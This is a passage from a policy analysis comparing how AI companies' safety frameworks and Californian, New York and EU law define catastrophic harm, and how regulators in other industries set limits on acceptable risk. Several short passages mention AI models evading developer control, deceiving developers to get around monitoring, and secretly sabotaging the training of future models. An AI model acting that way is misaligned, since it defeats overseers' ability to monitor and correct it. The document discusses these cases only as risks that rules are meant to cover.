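| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Safeguards before release at "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from one incident | No deployment while the residual risk is unacceptable |
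| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation; Covid-19 as the yardstick for new weapons | Safeguards and published risk reports; a promised delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" and "significant" harm, without figures | Internal approval of the residual risk before external release, with a safety case if the harm could be severe |
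| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Safeguards, which xAI tests partly by how often a model answers forbidden questions |
| Meta (2025) | Listed catastrophes, without figures | No release at high risk; a halt to development at critical risk |
| California, SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | Published safety rules, risk summaries and incident reports; no ban on release |
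| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar duties, faster incident reports and registration; no ban on release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant impact on the market, health, safety, rights or society, without figures | Assessment, mitigation and incident reports; the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

### What a company's own line commits it to

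Most of these policies require better safeguards for a model that crosses a threshold, and the company withholds the model only until those safeguards are ready. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that could do severe harm without safeguards. For significant harm, a simpler assessment is enough. In both cases, Google's own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

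These standards leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, called the company's standard for High capability "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. The definition of severe harm specifies which disasters the safeguards are meant to prevent, but not how reliably they must prevent them.

OpenAI's policy of halting at Critical capability sounds much stricter, and the company has now had to apply it. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that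 OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for a release in *Path to Astra*. A partial pause while the company improved its protections fits the policy's wording, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Meta's 2025 policy is stricter on paper because a high-risk model must stay inside the company. But its critical level is hard to reach when several companies have similar models.

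### Which regulators can stop a model

California's SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release for being too dangerous. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

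The law can still affect a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its framework under SB 53, rules out deployment while the residual risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI released a model whose residual risk it had judged unacceptable, it would break both the law and its own policy. But California lets each company decide what risk is acceptable. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a developer has to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the approach. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

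California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading companies it is trivial. The duty to publish may matter more than the fine, because investors, customers and journalists can see whether a company has kept its word.

New York came closer to a ban. The legislature's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act prohibited deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the prohibition, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which contains the final text, requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and allows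 the state to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

From January 2027, New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits any large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company that files correctly and pays can release a very dangerous model without breaching this clause. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid costs.

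New York is preparing to enforce the rest of the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a new enforcement team in November, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which is expected to start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

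The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model if a company's documents leave doubts about compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion.

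These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how much harm the Commission would need to expect before it used them. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also commit not to proceed with a model until they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the company may have to keep the model off the market or recall it, though a recall could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

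The US government took a different approach in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Export law is poorly suited to this purpose because it mainly governs who gets a technology, and a biological attack by an American citizen would do just as much harm as one by a foreigner.

The state laws set a precise severity threshold but give no power to ban a model for crossing it, whereas the EU can have a model withdrawn without having defined a precise threshold. This is partly reasonable, because companies should be able to predict when a reporting duty applies, and an official deciding whether to withdraw a model may need discretion to consider probability, safeguards and benefits. But a developer in Europe cannot tell from the definition alone whether a possible attack with 500 victims would be enough for its model to be withdrawn.

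### Injuries, incidents and contributions

Small differences in wording can matter as much as the numbers. SB 53 counts serious injuries equally with deaths, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would cross its threshold. The figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only "fatalities", though the framework also refers more broadly to severe harm, and the company must follow California's definition anyway. The difference is large for chemical weapons. A threshold based only on deaths would miss an attack like the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed fewer than 20 people but injured thousands, some of them severely.

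The state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident, so a model could cause far more total harm than the threshold without the law applying. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud approaches $1 billion. Or suppose a gang attacks 60 hospitals over a year and one patient dies in each. Whether this counts as 60 incidents or one campaign could decide whether the law applies, and neither state defines "incident". The requirement does exclude harms that build up from millions of ordinary uses, where it would be very difficult to establish what the model had caused.

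SB 53 further limits the ways in which the harm can happen. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under California's limit on cyberattacks, an incident counts if a model attacks a power grid by itself and 100 people die. It probably doesn't count if a skilled criminal causes the same deaths by using the model to find the flaw and approving each step, because a human supervised the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers both kinds of attack, but its severity threshold is higher and would exclude one that killed 100 people. California's list doesn't include manipulation.

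Neither state defines "materially contribute". A model that found the mistake that had held up an attacker's experiment for months would surely have contributed materially to the attack, while one that translated a page of a textbook probably would not have. A court might find it harder to decide about a model that saved an expert two weeks of routine work. The standard is easier to meet than a requirement that the attack would have been impossible without the model. That requirement would excuse almost any developer whose model had a substitute.

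Both states exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model added nothing to what is in a library book, but can't make that argument about a rival's chatbot. In this respect the state laws are stricter than the company policies that take competitors' models into account.

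Some duties apply at a much lower level of harm. If someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the event is a critical safety incident if it causes even one death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The authorities can therefore learn about some failures before 50 people have been harmed.

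### Slow harm and the removal of persuasion

A definition can also leave out harms that develop slowly and can be undone. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm meets the last criterion only if there is no feasible way to remedy it.

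Persuasion was one of the categories in OpenAI's 2023 policy. The company removed it in April 2025, saying that the risks did not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used the models after release.

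Google made the opposite choice five months later. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. Google agrees that this kind of harm tends to develop more slowly and that society can defend itself. For those reasons it avoids the most expensive security for the model's weights, while OpenAI dropped the category for similar reasons.

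The EU's Code then required OpenAI to address manipulation again. The Frontier Governance Framework covers influence operations and election interference, but without the capability tiers it sets for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release is usually better than testing beforehand.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's position. Even if a laboratory test shows that a model can change people's minds in a ten-minute conversation, its effect on an election also depends on how many voters it reaches, whom they trust and what the other side does. A developer that runs its own service can look for coordinated campaigns and close the accounts behind them. If the campaigns are small, withholding the model from everyone because of them would make little sense.

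OpenAI's argument is weaker when manipulation has a large effect. Voters can't simply rerun an election once the winner has taken office, and people can only correct a deception they notice. The permanent dictatorship discussed earlier might begin with manipulation that killed nobody. Monitoring doesn't work once people run published weights on their own computers, and OpenAI has published the weights of some models. Its reasons support different safeguards for manipulation, but they don't show that a threshold is unnecessary, especially for an open-weight release.

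Anthropic's policy includes harm that comes long after its cause. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could, through sabotage, irreversibly make a global catastrophe much more likely in later years. For example, a model might secretly interfere with how a company trains future models. This is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. Nobody would have to die at the time of the sabotage, so a definition based on deaths in a single incident would probably miss it until too late.

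### How much damage counts as one death

Any definition that offers a choice between deaths and money implies an exchange rate:

implied value per person = money threshold ÷ number of people

California's threshold of $1 billion or 50 people equates to $20 million per person. One plausible reading of OpenAI's higher threshold is $200 billion or 2,000 people, which equates to $100 million per person.

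| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, on one reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper mark | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

OpenAI's figure is very uncertain because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are both vague. A threshold of 9,000 people or $200 billion gives a rate of about $22 million per person, while 2,000 people or $900 billion gives $450 million.

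Legislators almost certainly did not calculate these rates. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gave the threshold as 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million a person. A later analysis gave it as 50 people or $1 billion, which doubles the implied value to $20 million. New York made the same change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* described a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in December 2025. The state had adopted California's definition by the time of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

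The rates still affect which disasters count. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $710 million, so California's two lines are reasonably close together. OpenAI's are much further apart. An attack that killed 2,000 people, a loss worth about $28 billion, would cross its line. A cyberattack that killed nobody but did $150 billion of damage would not, although that damage is equivalent to more than 10,000 deaths at the same value. A company could argue that people can rebuild and insure property but cannot replace the dead, but it should then accept that its policy is much less sensitive to economic attacks than to lethal ones.

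The two halves of a definition are also alternatives, and an incident can fall just short of both. Suppose a model-assisted attack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and does $900 million of damage. It crosses neither of California's lines, but an attack that killed 51 people and did no damage at all would count. A combined test would avoid this:

people killed or seriously injured ÷ 50 + property damage ÷ $1 billion > 1

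The first attack scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, well over the threshold, and the second scores 1.02. A combined test is slightly harder to explain but treats similar harms more alike.

The definitions also differ in which financial losses they count. California and New York count damage to property, including intangible property, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage. If an attack closed a large port for a month, the lost trade would clearly be economic damage, but lawyers could argue about how much of it was a loss of property. New York also excludes falls in the value of shares. Without that exclusion, bad news that cut a trillion-dollar company's share value by 0.1% would count as $1 billion of damage.

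### Why one company has two lines

OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains its basis for managing what it considers the most serious risks, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements. Anthropic also distinguishes its own approach from legal compliance. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document.

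Having two thresholds is reasonable if they trigger different actions. A report costs a company little, so a low threshold for reporting makes sense even if most reports are unimportant. A halt to development can cost billions of dollars and delay benefits to millions of people, so a company may want to reserve it for much larger harms. But OpenAI's two documents both affect decisions about release. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 300 people. This harm is below the Preparedness Framework's threshold but well above that of the governance framework, which bars deployment if the residual risk is unacceptable.

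Lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 may change less in practice than it seems to. For biological and chemical weapons, the governance framework's upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The lower of the two is still the test of help to novices described earlier, so the same capability triggers the safeguards. A company that derived its capability thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would normally look for weaker abilities too after such a large cut.

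OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", which matters because a company's best safety researchers have limited time. But a high threshold excludes an attack that kills 300 people or a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. Disasters of that size are probably more likely than those that kill thousands, and may be early signs of them. OpenAI says that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, but those measures don't include the same commitment to hold back a model.

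A low threshold covers these cases but groups very different harms together. Many airliner crashes kill more than fifty people. California's definition treats a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of five million alike, so a company could comply with the law by focusing on the more likely risk while neglecting the worse one. If crossing the threshold automatically led to a ban, the law would also stop many models whose benefits far outweighed their risks. Google sensibly uses two levels to treat moderate and extreme harms differently, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell where one level ends and the other begins.

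The severity threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk is unlikely to change soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but doesn't require this for "catastrophic risk". OpenAI has asked California to strengthen other parts of the law, such as by requiring companies to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training.

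## How much probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and who should say

California's lawmakers defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but did not say how likely it has to be. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, did set a limit on likelihood. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

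A severity threshold can't determine whether a model should be released unless someone also sets a limit on probability. California's definition requires only a "material" risk, which could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

### Limits on the risk to one person

HSE sorts risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below a lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. Between these limits, people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

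HSE's limits for one person's yearly risk of death are:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

Risks in most British industries are well below the upper limits. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident in 1999–2000. HSE said that the upper limits "rarely bite", so in practice the ALARP duty matters more.

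Under that duty, a company must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn by HSE, covered sites that store dangerous chemicals. It mentioned a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit for risks close to the upper limit. Suppose an AI developer's safeguards leave an expected 0.5 deaths a year, and a stricter filter would halve that for $20 million a year. Preventing 0.25 deaths a year is worth about $3.6 million at the $14.2 million value used earlier, so the filter costs 5.6 times its benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a developer close to the limit would still have to install it.

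Nuclear regulators also set limits for individuals. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation bases its decisions on HSE's three-region framework. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that, for an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If those other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal is a risk of no more than 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC set a similar goal for cancer deaths.

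Limits on each person's risk of death would hardly ever stop an AI model, because the people at risk are spread across the world. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million people, a thousandth of humanity. An average person's yearly risk of death rises by only 1 in a million, which HSE calls broadly acceptable. Individual limits suit a factory, where a few people live beside the danger, but for a model the regulator needs a limit on how many people die at once.

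### Limits on large accidents

HSE's figure of 50 deaths is a limit of this second type. It comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had several large oil and chemical installations. Officials studied how an accident there could harm people nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE later used that judgement as a benchmark for other sites.

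To extend a benchmark like this to other sizes of accident, regulators draw an F-N curve, a graph of how often events that kill N or more people are expected. A common form for the limit is

F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

The limit is F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ, where F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumed a = 1. The benchmark of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths then gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year. With a = 2, the same benchmark gives C = 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5, and the limit for 1,000 deaths becomes 0.5 ÷ 1,000², or 1 in 2 million a year.

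| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit with a = 1 | Yearly limit with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

With safeguards, the model in the earlier example carried a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. This probability is 50 times the limit with a = 1 and 5,000 times the limit with a = 2.

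This does not prove that the model is too dangerous to release. HSE wrote that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Dam engineers use their own F-N limits. Anyone who uses HSE's method for an AI model has to justify the numerical limit separately.

Other regulators' limits on acceptable risk vary so much that it would be easy to find one to support almost any decision. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities considered a frequency of 1 in a million a year acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities wanted 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, though it covers different activities. Limits on individual risk vary much less, and many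 regulators use 1 in a million a year.

### What the exponent commits a regulator to

With a = 1, a regulator gives a death in a large accident the same weight as a death in a small one. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people is allowed one such accident every 5,000 years, while a site whose only possible accident kills 1,000 is allowed one every 100,000 years. Both limits equal 0.01 expected deaths a year.

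With a = 2, an accident that kills a million people may contribute only 1 expected death every 2 million years, compared with 1 every century for an accident that kills 50. The regulator is in effect treating each death in the larger accident as 20,000 times as bad. The steeper line also allows a higher probability for accidents smaller than the benchmark than the shallower line does, as the row for ten deaths shows.

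The Dutch nuclear regulator has chosen a = 2. Its limit, according to Koessler and colleagues, is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and falls with the square of the death toll, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year. HSE's line would permit such an accident 10,000 times as often.

Setting a = 2 is open to the objection raised earlier against counting large disasters more heavily, which is that dying is no worse for a victim when others die on the same day. HSE's guidance for chemical sites reported that research had questioned this weighting, and it told inspectors to rely on the total number of expected deaths instead. The total is also useful because sites that meet the same F-N limit can have very different totals. A site that sat exactly on the a = 1 line for every size of accident from 50 deaths to a million would have about 0.11 expected deaths a year, eleven times as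 many as a site with only one possible accident on the line.

A regulator could still choose an exponent slightly above 1 to allow for the harms that a death count leaves out, such as overwhelmed hospitals or a war. An exponent of 2 seems far too high for this purpose, because at a million deaths it would be justified only if these other harms were thousands of times as bad as the deaths.

Neither exponent gives a usable limit for human extinction. With a = 1, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 800 billion a year, and nobody could show that any technology meets it. An F-N limit also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the permanent losses that make a harm existential. A regulator would need a separate rule for existential risk.

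### A model, a company or the whole industry

A limit means little unless it specifies what it applies to. HSE's benchmark covers a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls on one site, or a whole pipeline. An operator therefore can't divide a site into ten units and claim the full allowance for each. But the benchmark does not cap the industry's total risk. If 1,000 sites were all exactly at the limit, Britain could expect, on average, one accident every five years that killed 50 or more people.

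Suppose a regulator set an annual probability limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-assisted events that kill at least 1,000 people, and five companies each offered four models.

| The limit applies to | What each model may add, with equal shares | Yearly total for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Each company | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The whole industry | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

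The same number is twenty times as strict in the last row as in the first. These totals assume that the risks add up, which is mostly true of accidents and loss of control but less true of deliberate misuse. For misuse, dividing the allowance by twenty could be stricter than necessary.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that people bear the combined risk from all the companies, so the limit that matters to them is one for the whole industry. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, mentioned earlier, in a similar way, starting from the whole aircraft. Failures of aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours, and the new target was fewer than one. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that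 target, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

An aircraft manufacturer can divide the allowed probability of catastrophe among its own systems, but no one is in a position to divide it among competing AI companies. Equal shares would give a company with a thousand users as much as one with a billion. An auction would favour the richest companies, and a first-come rule would let the current leaders use up the allowance before anyone else had a model. A limit for each company is easier to enforce because the company can choose which of its models to restrict, but the total allowed risk rises with every new competitor. A regulator could start with company limits and tighten them as the industry grows.

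A probability limit also has to suit the types of harm and the time period it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI regulator set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each would have to be stricter than a combined limit. A yearly limit fits the business calendar, but an assessment that counted only the harm in the first twelve months after a release would miss a biological attack that took several years to prepare.

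### Proposals for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. The commitment let them define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm, and most have done so.

Koessler and colleagues want probability to play a larger part. They would have companies choose a risk threshold and use it to set capability thresholds. They argue mainly that a limit on harm itself helps align companies' conduct with society's concerns. A company can also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it is less likely to spend heavily on one while neglecting a worse one. And it decides what is acceptable before it knows how its new model has performed, when it has less reason to talk itself into a lenient answer. Ziosi and colleagues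 describe the same order in established risk management, where organisations set their criteria during planning, before they analyse any risks.

However, a company with a fixed limit has a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate between several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors would judge how much a model helps with each step: coming up with the idea, then obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the organism. An assessor who judged only one step could not easily adjust the total to suit the company.

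They also argue that a risk threshold should "inform" a decision and not determine it, because the estimates are so unreliable. If a model crossed the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or it might have to pay for further tests by outsiders. A company could keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability was very beneficial. This flexibility is reasonable for a careful company, but a careless one could use it to ignore every inconvenient estimate, so the proposal would be much stronger if a regulator had a veto.

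Caputo and colleagues reported on a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They recommended sorting AI systems into tiers, for example "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with the precautions for each tier fixed in advance. In one of their illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. They would use numbers wherever possible, which they thought might suit cyberattacks because past incidents provide a baseline and small attacks are likely to come before large ones. Where numbers are too uncertain, they would use detailed scenarios, and capabilities only if scenarios did not work either.

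They also proposed a safety buffer that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and a developer estimates the risk at 1 in 300,000, but the estimate could be ten times too low. With a tenfold buffer, the developer would have to treat the risk as 1 in 30,000, which is over the limit. The buffer gives the developer a reason to improve its evidence, because a more precise estimate might bring the same model under the limit without new safeguards.

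A company could have a "risk budget" and meet it with whichever safeguards reduce the risk most cheaply, or a regulator could require specific safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues saw a case for both. A budget encourages companies to invent better safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Until that is possible, it seems safer to require the obvious ones, such as strong protection against theft of the model's weights.

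Caputo and colleagues think some very capable systems may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the developer adds, if attackers can remove or get around them. HSE has taken the same approach to a few substances. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, because it was so hard to control that HSE could not be confident in any precaution.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on refusing to release models in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. They recommend intolerable-risk thresholds with wide margins of safety in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. They argue that a company's plan has to include not releasing a model that approaches one of these thresholds, because safeguards are often too weak to be the only defence.

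None of these three proposals gives a maximum yearly probability for an AI-assisted event that kills a given number of people. They describe what kind of limit to set and leave the level to society. This is understandable, since the level is partly a moral choice, but a developer who wanted a numerical limit today would have to invent one or take it from another industry.

### Fixed limits against case-by-case judgement

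A fixed limit and a cost-benefit test can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose the model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 5,000 deaths is worth $1 billion a year. The expected harm is half a death a year, or $7.1 million, so the benefits are about 140 times the harm. But the risk is 50 times HSE's extended limit. Withholding the model to comply would cost society about $2 billion for each death avoided. Few people would defend that when hospitals could save hundreds of lives with the same money.

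A cost-benefit test with no limit has the opposite problem. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year but might cause an attack that kills a million people, a loss of $14.2 trillion at the same value per life. The benefits outweigh the expected harm unless the yearly chance of the attack exceeds about 1 in 140. At that level, the attack would be more likely than not within a century. HSE objects to purely cost-based rules for reasons that apply here: they put no upper bound on risk, while society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept even when unlikely.

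HSE combines the two approaches. It sets a fixed upper limit on risk, out of fairness to the people exposed, and weighs costs against benefits below that limit. This structure would suit AI too, but the limit should not be copied from the one for chemical plants. For a million deaths, the extended line gives 1 in 100 million a year and the cost-benefit test gives 1 in 140. A sensible limit for a very valuable technology could lie anywhere between them.

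The benefits should affect where the limit is set, but they do not excuse anyone for crossing it later, a distinction Koessler and colleagues make. A regulator that expects AI to bring large medical advances can set a more lenient limit at the start. But if a company is allowed to argue on the day of release that its model is too useful to hold back, it will make that argument every time, and the limit will achieve very little.

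The benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death by looking at aviation, which has good accident records, and using the companies' revenues as a measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue. Caputo and colleagues would like benefits to count eventually but would concentrate on harms until the measurements improve. But a regulator that ignores benefits for now will probably set limits that are too strict.

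A limit can reasonably be stricter for a new danger than for an existing one. For most new housing near a chemical site, HSE advises against planning permission if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000. That is ten times as strict as HSE's upper limit for the public, because it costs much less to refuse permission for new houses than to make an existing site safer. By the same reasoning, a regulator could set a stricter limit for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model through a service, because publication is irreversible.

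Even in older industries, officials treat many of these numbers as guidance. HSE called its criteria guidelines to be used with common sense and "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". The NRC's safety goals were not a regulation, though they influenced later ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced its 1988 guidance on aircraft systems, has no legal force and describes one acceptable way to meet the binding rule. The principles have lasted, though. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework behind them. These regulators can allow some flexibility because they have inspectors, accident records and the power to intervene. An AI company that applies a flexible limit to itself has much less to stop it from loosening that limit.

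The strongest reason against an automatic rule is that the probability may be little more than a guess. If two competent teams could estimate the same risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a rule with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would make the release depend on which team the developer hired. For now, a limit is probably most useful as a trigger for outside review. If a credible estimate exceeds it, the developer should pause the release until an independent body has examined the evidence. This would prevent the developer from dismissing the estimate on its own authority, without treating the number as more reliable than it is.

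### What experts want

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about many of these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited came from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Participants came in fairly even numbers from universities, government, companies and civil society, but nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

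The participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also thought that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods of estimating risk were lacking (1.23).

For risk thresholds, they favoured a framework close to HSE's, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty between the two to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (1.22), but were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing one should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release, mainly because they did not trust the risk estimates. This matches Koessler and colleagues'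 position, possibly because Schuett worked on both papers and the survey drew on the earlier one.

The participants had no clear preference about how to choose the level. They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but not the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). They also agreed (0.82) that limits from other industries might not apply to AI, so they probably supported borrowing the general approach more than the numbers.

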